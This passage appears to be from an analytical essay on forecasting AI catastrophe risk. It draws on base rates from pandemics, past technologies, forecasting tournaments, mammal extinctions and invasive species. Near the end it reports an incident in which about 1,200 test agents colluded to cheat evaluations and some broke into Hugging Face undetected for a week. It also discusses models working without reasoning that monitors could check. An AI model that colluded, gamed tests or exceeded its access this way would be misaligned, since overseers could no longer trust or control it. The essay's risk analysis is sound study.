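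Marani and colleagues put the current rate of natural 1918-scale pandemics at 0.114% a year. Adding the laboratory risk would raise the total to between 0.13% and 0.91% if a laboratory pandemic were of similar scale, which is uncertain. The natural record would still be a good guide to the total risk at the lower end of that range, but it would omit almost nine-tenths of the risk at the upper end. Another century of data on natural epidemics would not help determine which end is closer to the truth.

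## The case from past technologies that AI catastrophe is unlikely

So far no laboratory pathogen has killed a tenth of humanity, and neither has any other technology. Some people infer that AI probably won't either. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. People have introduced many technologies, several of which transformed society.
2. Alarms about new technologies have been common, and most of the predicted disasters never came.
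3. No technology has killed a large share of humanity.
4. AI is another technology, and people will adapt to it as they adapted to earlier ones.

If all four hold, AI is unlikely to kill a large share of humanity.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, some members of one team argued that the logistics of killing a tenth of the world's population made this "a very low probability event based on the base rate". *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, notes that calls to regulate speculative AI risks resemble earlier calls to regulate nuclear energy. It names the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as a defender of "permissionless innovation", under which governments would mostly enforce existing laws. The fullest case for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan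 and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### How many technologies, and which ones

The strength of the clean record as evidence depends on which technologies are counted. Suppose n technologies each had the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, and none did. If the outcomes are independent, as in separate drug trials, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p. There is no agreed list of technologies, so the counts in the table are illustrative.

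| Reference class | Number | Upper bound on the chance per technology |
|---|---|---|
| Notable inventions of every kind | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet | 20 | 14% |
| Technologies that could kill a tenth of humanity within a few years | 2 | 78% |

The thousand inventions give the lowest upper bound on the risk, but most of them, like the bicycle, could never have killed a tenth of humanity, so their harmlessness is little evidence about AI. Electricity and the internet are closer comparisons, but there are few such technologies. If each of twenty had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be an 8% chance that none did.

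A defender of the argument can reply that counting these technologies greatly understates the evidence, because people have used most of them for decades. This is a good reply if the danger is an accident that could happen in any year, but a weaker one if the danger comes from a capability that no earlier technology had.

The record also depends on which deaths count as caused by a technology. Few people would count the epidemics that ships carried to the Americas after 1492 as a catastrophe caused by shipping, because the immediate cause of death was disease. But a forecaster who excludes them should also exclude a future pandemic that AI helped someone start.

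### Near misses and survivors

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the argument. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity in the 81 years since 1945, but by the rule of three, this rules out only a yearly chance above about 3.7%. At that rate, such a war would be almost certain before 2100, so the record alone is consistent with nearly any estimate of the risk.

Near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, provide evidence about the process that could cause a catastrophe, even though they don't count as catastrophes themselves. Suppose there had been ten such crises, each with a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all ten without a war would be 35%, so avoiding war would not be surprising. Someone who counted only wars would then record zero, just as they would if there had been no crises.

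Defenders can answer that when a crisis ends peacefully, it shows that restraint and safeguards work. Such a crisis is reassuring if several independent safeguards were still in place, but alarming if only one officer's decision prevented a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by leaving military AI out of their analysis. For accidents with civilian AI, they think the right comparison is nuclear power, where a country that neglects safety mostly harms itself. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no equivalent race in nuclear power. This limit is reasonable, but an estimate of the total risk from AI has to include military AI.

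Survivors can only observe a history without human extinction, which slightly weakens the bound from humanity's survival. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nine-tenths to record it. Survivorship bias is therefore small at this threshold, and the absence of past catastrophes is real evidence.

### What failed alarms show

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe two past alarms about technology in the United States. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals. It later lifted the restrictions,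 and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they write that many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but that this had not happened.

How much these failures say about the next alarm depends on how often people also raise alarms about real dangers. Suppose 1% of new technologies are catastrophically dangerous, and people raise alarms about 95% of those and 50% of the harmless ones. The chance that a technology is dangerous, given an alarm, is then

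0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.50) = 1.9%.

If 1% of technologies are dangerous, and people raise alarms about 95% of dangerous technologies and 95% of harmless ones, then a technology that prompts an alarm still has a 1% chance of being dangerous. A long list of false alarms is therefore a reason to ignore the alarm and use the base rate. It justifies an estimate below the base rate only if people are less likely to raise alarms about dangerous technologies than about harmless ones.

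Repeated failure is also compatible with a real danger, as the late arrival of H5N1 in mainland Australia showed.

People sometimes prevent a predicted disaster by acting on the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation, until regulation made them bear the costs. The low accident rates that followed are partly due to that regulation, so they are poor evidence that the next technology will be safe without any. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, since they want governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

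### The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a "normal" technology, like electricity, which may transform society, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. They think most benefits and risks arise at the later stages, where there are many opportunities to intervene.

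Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers around it. The early figures for AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. According to the September 2025 guide, almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

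Diffusion is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals that tried a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the tool look accurate in testing but did not help it give early warnings.

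This is good evidence that AI's economic effects will be gradual, but it is less informative about catastrophe. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he accepted their view of the labour market but not of the risks. They concede in the reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

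Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found vulnerabilities far faster than people can, yet defenders have gained more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the balance was "completely upset" for a time when computer worms first appeared, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended now. For biological attacks, they would rely on obstacles at later stages, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These are sensible defences, but the software example shows only that societies can recover from attacks that cost billions of dollars, not that they could recover from one that kills a tenth of humanity.

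*AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it is a "non sequitur" to conclude that AI is like earlier technologies. That is logically correct, but gradual effects would still give people time to notice problems and respond. That time helps only if people can see what is happening, which they could not with the amphibian fungus.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations won't give an AI system important powers until it has proved reliable in less important work, which would limit the danger from systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, which could undermine such tests, but they consider this an engineering problem that AI can also help to solve. They call this kind of catastrophe "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research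 could show whether it is.

That classification doesn't make the risk small. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 10% should act on a risk of 5% until the research is done. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not estimated probabilities. They could be right about the median even if the chance of catastrophe were 10%, because the median outcome would still not be a catastrophe. In the 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

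In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class. They don't think a probability can be drawn from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or past accidents, because none of these shows whether people could lose control of a very capable AI. If they are right, no one can use the history of technology to calculate that the risk is low, or that it is high. They still draw qualitative lessons from that history, which is consistent, but their work doesn't support a figure such as 0.1%.

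### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most thorough attempt so far to get such figures from forecasters. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions, and 89 were experts, mostly on particular risks. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their figures. The tournament awarded prizes for well-written reasons.

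The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-term questions. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. This method rewards effort if careful thought leads people towards the same answer, but it could also reward knowing what colleagues believe.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as the economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. The medians for extinction, which included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, were 0.38% and 3%.

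Base rates explain part of this gap. Forecasters with low estimates pointed out that nothing on this scale had happened before and that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. Those with high estimates stressed how fast AI had recently improved. But the lack of a precedent cannot be the whole explanation. Neither AI nor nuclear weapons had ever killed a tenth of humanity, yet the median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the figure for AI. Superforecasters may have found nuclear war easier to take seriously because the weapons already exist and their effects are known.

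A survey after the tournament helps separate disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive from disagreement about what it will do. Its questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree.

| Median chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
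| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Most of the disagreement between the groups was about what would happen after AGI arrived. The ratio in the second row is still 6, and it would be close to 1 if they had disagreed only about whether AGI would arrive. Extending the date to 2200 narrows the gap, which suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how quickly a disaster would follow. The comparison is rough because only 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts answered, and the last two questions covered extinction from any cause.

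The experts also disagreed with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a wider range than the gap between the two groups' medians. They suspect that the experts' estimates are biased upward because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it.

The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. People who start from such different assumptions can draw very different conclusions from the same clean record.

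### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
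|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved. If they count as one result, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

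Some forecasters made a base-rate argument that AI progress would be slow, because earlier claims about AI had been exaggerated. Between 2022 and 2025, that record misled them.

Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters had. For example, the median expert forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster forecast was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. AI experts also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, but there the experts' forecasts turned out to be closer to the truth.

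Individual forecasters also did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving trends, which continued. Predicting no change does well on such questions, but those questions hardly test whether a forecaster can recognise a structural break.

The results do not show who is right about catastrophe, because they mostly concern how fast AI improves. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% even when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Experts in the same survey put the chance of extinction from AI twice as high without that assumption. The institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and their beliefs about long-term risk.

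Adding more questions of the same kind would take a very long time to help. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the better forecaster scoring higher. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough by the usual logarithmic score, but the tournament has 38.

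### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June 2026 survey, which asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert gives a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI improves slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI improves fast enough to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

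These figures are close to the medians of the two groups in 2022, but here the same experts gave both, and their estimates differ by a factor of five depending on the pace they assume. For the period to 2030, their estimates are 0.08% and 1%, which differ by a factor of more than twelve.

The panel has also changed its mind about which past technologies resemble AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how important AI would be by 2040. Experts gave an average probability of 35% to an impact like electricity's, the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, and another 35% to a larger impact, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, having raised their estimates more than the experts had since the summer of 2025. Both groups therefore thought AI about as likely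 to exceed its usual reference class as to fall within it.

Forecasters may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

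Experts and superforecasters both think AI will probably cause a smaller disaster by 2050. Experts put the chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Some panellists expect such events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, as accidents led to rules that made steamboats and aircraft safer. This would work only if the early disasters were small enough to recover from and came long enough before a larger one for governments to act.

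## The case from extinctions and invasive species that AI is a serious risk

Counting past technologies gives a low estimate partly because most of them could never have killed millions of people. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt instead looked for properties shared by the causes of human catastrophes and waves of animal extinctions. He found several of them in AI and concluded that it would make catastrophes more frequent.

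### Seventeen human catastrophes

Steinhardt took his death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of disasters, leaving out technological accidents because they had killed far fewer people. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Only 17 of them killed at least 1% in less than a decade, and 11 of those have happened since 1500, which gives his base rate of 2% a year. His draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, names all 17.

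| Events since 1500 | Number | Deadliest | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famines | 6 | Deccan famine in India, 1630–32 | 1.4% |
| Epidemics | 3 | Influenza, 1918–20 | 2.2% |
| Wars | 2 | Second World War | 3.1% |

None of the 11 came close to killing 10% of humanity. The rate of 0.2% a year for that threshold is extrapolated from the pattern that an event ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. If the pattern holds, we would expect about 1.1 such events since 1500, with a 33% chance of seeing none. Only two events on the full list, the Plague of Justinian in the 540s (14.9%) and the Black Death (27.2%), passed 10%. Two in about 2,000 years is 0.1% a year, half the extrapolated rate.

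Steinhardt thinks that older disasters are missing from the lists, so the true rate could be higher. The rate could also have changed over time. He ran two statistical tests on the looser list of 85 events and found no clear change in their frequency between 1500 and 1900, but the years since about 1960 have been unusually calm. He also mentions a prehistoric collapse that supposedly killed 97% of people, possibly after the Toba eruption, but leaves it out of the rate. That was sensible, given the archaeological evidence that people in South Africa thrived through the eruption.

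### Extinctions after people arrived

The fossil record suggests that a species has roughly a one in a million chance of dying out in a given year. At that rate, about 4% of species should disappear over 40,000 years. According to Steinhardt, about 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as people spread around the world. The losses varied greatly by region.

| Region | Mammal species | Died out | Share |
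|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa and Arabia | 136 | 7 | 5% |
| South and South-East Asia | 97 | 8 | 8% |
| Rest of Eurasia and North Africa | 96 | 22 | 23% |
| South and Central America | 93 | 51 | 55% |
| North America | 86 | 57 | 66% |
| Australia, New Zealand and nearby islands | 56 | 38 | 68% |

The 34% covers only mammals that weighed more than 10 kg, of which 168 out of 493 species died out. There are more than 5,000 species of mammal, most of them small, and few small ones are known to have died out. If the 168 were nearly all the losses, only about 3% of mammal species disappeared, which is no more than expected from the background rate. The arrival of people was therefore a catastrophe for large mammals but not for mammals in general. Among the large ones, the share lost rose with size, from 11% of species under 50 kg to 79% of those over a tonne.

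The climate was also changing at the time. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, which concluded that people set off the extinctions in many parts of the world and that climate influenced when and where they happened. The regional pattern fits a large human role, because African mammals had time to develop defences as they evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, while mammals in Australia and the Americas did not.

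Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because when prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. Most pathogens don't exterminate their hosts for much the same reason. But people also ate many other animals and plants, so their numbers didn't fall when one prey species became rare, and they could keep hunting it. They also hunted in coordinated groups and used tools. On islands, the pigs, dogs and rats they brought did further damage.

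Habitat destruction has replaced hunting as the largest threat to species. In 2010 data on endangered species, Steinhardt counted about 360 threatened mainly by habitat destruction, 250 by invasive species and disease (including the chytrid fungus), and 130 by hunting or fishing. People usually destroy a habitat because they want the land for something else, and have no wish to harm the animals on it.

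### From shared causes to AI

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt accepts part of the argument from past technologies, writing that "the mere presence of technology cannot move us far above the base rate". Justifying a higher estimate therefore requires identifying a feature of AI that most earlier technologies lacked.

Some causes of past disasters, such as droughts, eruptions and shifts in climate, affect whole regions from the start. Others begin small and must grow to do widespread harm. Pathogens and invasive species grow by copying themselves, while armies and bands of hunters grow by coordinating. These causes do the most harm to victims that have had no chance to adapt to them.

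He argues that AI combines these properties. An AI system can copy itself and learn quickly from new data, and people have not adapted to AI. Humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, whereas developers might train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size. AI systems may also seek power, as coordinated groups of people have done. If AI put many people out of work, it could cause political unrest, which has contributed to many past wars and famines.

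He also lists reasons for a lower estimate: earlier technologies caused no catastrophe, and AI could help prevent famines or make societies richer and calmer. He gives these less weight because many technologies could do the same, while almost none can replicate, adapt and coordinate.

He estimates the chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. The historical rate gives a 5% chance of one within 25 years, and he expects AI to add 10 percentage points, or about 0.4% a year. That is twice his historical rate for all causes combined. But the 10 points are a personal judgement, and the data in the post don't determine them. His draft gives the same 10% but lacks the paragraph on reasons for a lower estimate.

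The larger problem is that he chose his cases by their outcome. Studying past disasters shows how often their causes had a certain property, but a forecaster needs to know how often things with that property cause disasters. As with failed alarms, the answer depends on how common the property is among harmless things.

Suppose one new thing in a thousand is catastrophically dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones copy themselves. If 40% of harmless things also copy themselves, learning that something does so raises the chance that it is dangerous only from 0.1% to 0.125%. If just 1% of harmless things copy themselves, the chance rises to almost 5%. Self-replication is rare among technologies, which supports Steinhardt's argument, but it is universal among living things, so it can't explain why the chytrid fungus was deadly and most other fungi were not.

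His historical rate also includes disasters that have little to do with these properties. Six of the 11 events since 1500 were famines. Without them, the rate of events that kill at least 1% of humanity falls from 2% a year to about 1%.

### Estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) calculated probabilities from several reference classes as a starting point before considering more specific arguments about AI. For each class, the table shows the implied chance of human extinction in the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

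| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that faced a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that could have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

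He gives the most weight to the species class, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest. Within each class he weights estimates equally by default, but he gives less weight to estimates that largely repeat one another, and occasionally follows his intuition. The 58.5% for products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, which has little to do with extinction. He considers that class one of the least informative.

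The invention class is the simplest to work through. Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of historical inventions for those that might have led an observer to fear extinction. None caused it. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, he used a prior that acts like half an extinction and half a survival added to the record. After n inventions without an extinction,

chance for the next one = 0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2).

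When he grouped similar inventions together, he got 5% for a fifty-year period, which implies that n was 9. When he counted each invention separately, he got about 0.6% from the same history, which implies that n was about 81. The estimate also depends on the prior, and a prior under which all probabilities are equally plausible would give 1/(n + 2), or 9% for nine groups. He says these figures should perhaps serve as upper bounds, because they don't account for humanity's long survival.

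The estimate from the species class depends even more on which species the forecaster counts. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after people arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the estimate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaging over all eight gives 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

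The right average depends on why humans were dangerous. If it was because they were cleverer than the animals around them, other apes and monkeys belong in the reference class. If it was because they could accumulate technology and coordinate in large numbers, only humans belong in it. The data can't show which explanation is correct, because humans are the only species with those abilities.

Even the 50% is a share of species, so it equals the chance of human extinction only if people are as vulnerable as a typical large animal of that time. People breed slowly, which made many of those animals easy to exterminate, but there are more than eight billion of us, living in almost every kind of habitat.

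Speed is another source of disagreement. The ancient extinctions took thousands of years, so an AI that acted at the same pace would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. Freitas-Groff also considers measuring time by computation instead of years, in which case a superhuman AI could do as much thinking within decades as humanity had done up to those extinctions. He gives some weight to both measures.

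He concludes that reference classes support a chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The top of this range is close to 16.5%, his highest ten-year figure for the species class. He got that figure by multiplying 67%, the share of megafauna genera (groups of related species) that died out, by a 24.7% chance that AI does enough computation within ten years.

The average of this range depends heavily on the method used. His overall arithmetic mean is about 4%, but his geometric mean is about 0.03%. The arithmetic mean mostly reflects the highest estimates, while the geometric mean gives much more weight to those near zero. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and their geometric mean is about 0.1%.

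Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and it contains at least one mistake. The geometric mean he reports for AI systems so far, 0.14%, is higher than the largest estimate in that class. The work is most useful for showing which assumptions produce a high or low figure. An estimate well above 10% relies heavily on what humans did to other large animals.

He gets higher figures, from 5% to 60%, for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control, with averages of 16% to 26%. He bases these on comparisons such as the share of land that people use and the share of the economy that governments spend. People might still direct what AI systems do with those resources, so the figures are not probabilities of catastrophe.

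### Is AI like an invasive species?

Most introduced species do no great harm. Under the tens rule, a rule of thumb in invasion biology, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. That makes 1% overall, although mammals and birds often succeed much more often than the rule predicts. Introduced species cause extinctions even more rarely. In the island bird data that Freitas-Groff uses, each introduced species of predatory mammal raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and plant-eating mammals did not raise it.

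These rates are good evidence that novelty alone isn't very dangerous. They are weaker evidence about AI, because developers are trying to make systems as capable as possible, while most introduced species are not especially formidable. Developers also keep releasing new systems. If each of 100 introductions had an independent 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. The risks from different AI systems are probably not independent, since developers train them in similar ways, so repeated releases add less risk than this if the first systems prove safe.

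Developers also choose how to build AI and can discard systems that behave badly, which makes AI seem more like a domestic animal than an invader such as the black rat. Freitas-Groff accepts that this could make his species estimates too high. But developers can select only for behavior they can observe, and a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. And although pigs and dogs served the people who bred them, they helped to wipe out island species. Breeding protected the owners and no one else, so a group that controlled a powerful AI could likewise be safe from it while others were not.

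People can also respond to a threat within years. Mammoths could not work out why their numbers were falling, and they could adapt only by evolving over many generations. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a lower risk for humans than for large mammals. It depends on people noticing the danger in time and on AI systems not adapting faster than people can. In the case of the amphibian fungus, people took two decades to notice the danger. A slow loss of control would leave more time to respond, but it might also be harder to recognise.

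Steinhardt himself says that a species that drives another extinct must not depend on its victim. AI currently depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. This is a good argument against extinction in the near future, but it would weaken if robots took over that work. It also doesn't rule out a smaller catastrophe. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could keep the machines running, and people could use AI to kill others even if the AI had no goals of its own.

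AI would not hunt people or infect them with a disease of its own, but Freitas-Groff argues that hunting, disease and overharvesting are all ways in which one species expands without regard for its neighbours, as a superhuman AI might do. He adds that a system pursuing a goal could kill the last survivors of a disaster, whom an asteroid or an epidemic might spare. Both points are plausible reasons for concern. But the broader the comparison becomes, the less the historical extinction rates apply, because the rate at which hunters killed mammoths is no evidence of how an AI would treat people.

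### The objection that AI has no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such calculations in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They place events on a spectrum by how well past cases predict new ones. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. Political events are harder to estimate, since before 2015 a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction caused by AI much further along the spectrum.

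They contrast AI with asteroids. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage it would do. AI has no equivalent theory. They argue that estimates of AI risk therefore rest only on intuition, and that governments should not impose costly restrictions based on a number they cannot justify to the public.

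Freitas-Groff agrees that superhuman AI is unprecedented, but thinks some comparisons are more plausible than others and that the spread of results is informative. His results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to guide policy by itself, but it gives no reason to treat the risk as zero.

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost 0.01% as much as human extinction and would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth. If p is the chance of extinction without the restriction, the restriction is worthwhile when 0.1 × p is greater than 0.0001, or when p is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the restriction as too costly is acting as if p were below 0.1%, even if it never states a figure.

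Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This position is coherent, but where to put the burden of proof is a value judgement and doesn't make the risk any smaller. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that this prediction is uncertain too.

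Policies that help whatever the level of risk are easy to decide on, so the dispute is about those that are worthwhile only if the risk is high enough. The restriction in the example has a threshold of 0.1%. Freitas-Groff's estimates range from 0.01% to more than 16%, so the choice depends on which of his comparisons a government finds most convincing.

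## What has changed in AI, and how to combine it with the record

Comparisons with extinct mammals and past inventions give a very wide range of estimates. To narrow it, a forecaster can ask why earlier technologies never killed a large share of humanity, and whether the same reasons apply to AI. Most earlier technologies did nothing unless a person operated them, and only living organisms and computer worms could copy themselves. The technologies spread slowly and usually failed in one place at a time, so people had time to fix a fault before it did more harm.

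### Which of these conditions AI still meets

AI systems now do a lot without an operator. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI traced a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to its own system. OpenAI had been testing agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board to cheat on the tests, and that 700 worked together on the break-in. The incident shows that large groups of agents can do serious things nobody asked for, though it doesn't show that these agents had lasting goals of their own.

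The second condition, that a technology can't copy itself, is harder to judge. A model is a set of files, so anyone who has it can run as many copies as their computers allow. To copy itself without permission, a system would also have to obtain computing power and install the copies. Coordination among agents in a company's own test is not evidence of this.

Evidence on how quickly AI spreads is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so organisations still have reason to adopt AI slowly. But new abilities spread quickly between developers. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the Chinese company Moonshot passed OpenAI's February 2026 record in July, just over five months later.

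The same data show that few companies lead the field. Since September 2024, 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have set a new ECI record. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all at once. However, these data don't show how many organisations depend on each model, and dozens of slightly weaker models could serve as substitutes.

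There may also be less time for repair. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack for a week. That is far shorter than the two decades it took to detect the amphibian fungus, but agents can do a lot in a week.

Overseers may also have less evidence of what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning, and monitors can check that text for signs of trouble. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested that model without written reasoning and roughly estimated that it has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

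### Testing, withheld models and new rules

Other changes lower the risk. Outside testers now examine some AI models before release, whereas companies made steamboats and aircraft safer mainly after accidents. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and judged it unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a later test, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model at tasks with checkable answers, but still unlikely to automate AI research fully.

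The 38 tasks were too easy to show the full extent of Mythos 5's abilities, so METR also relied on information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

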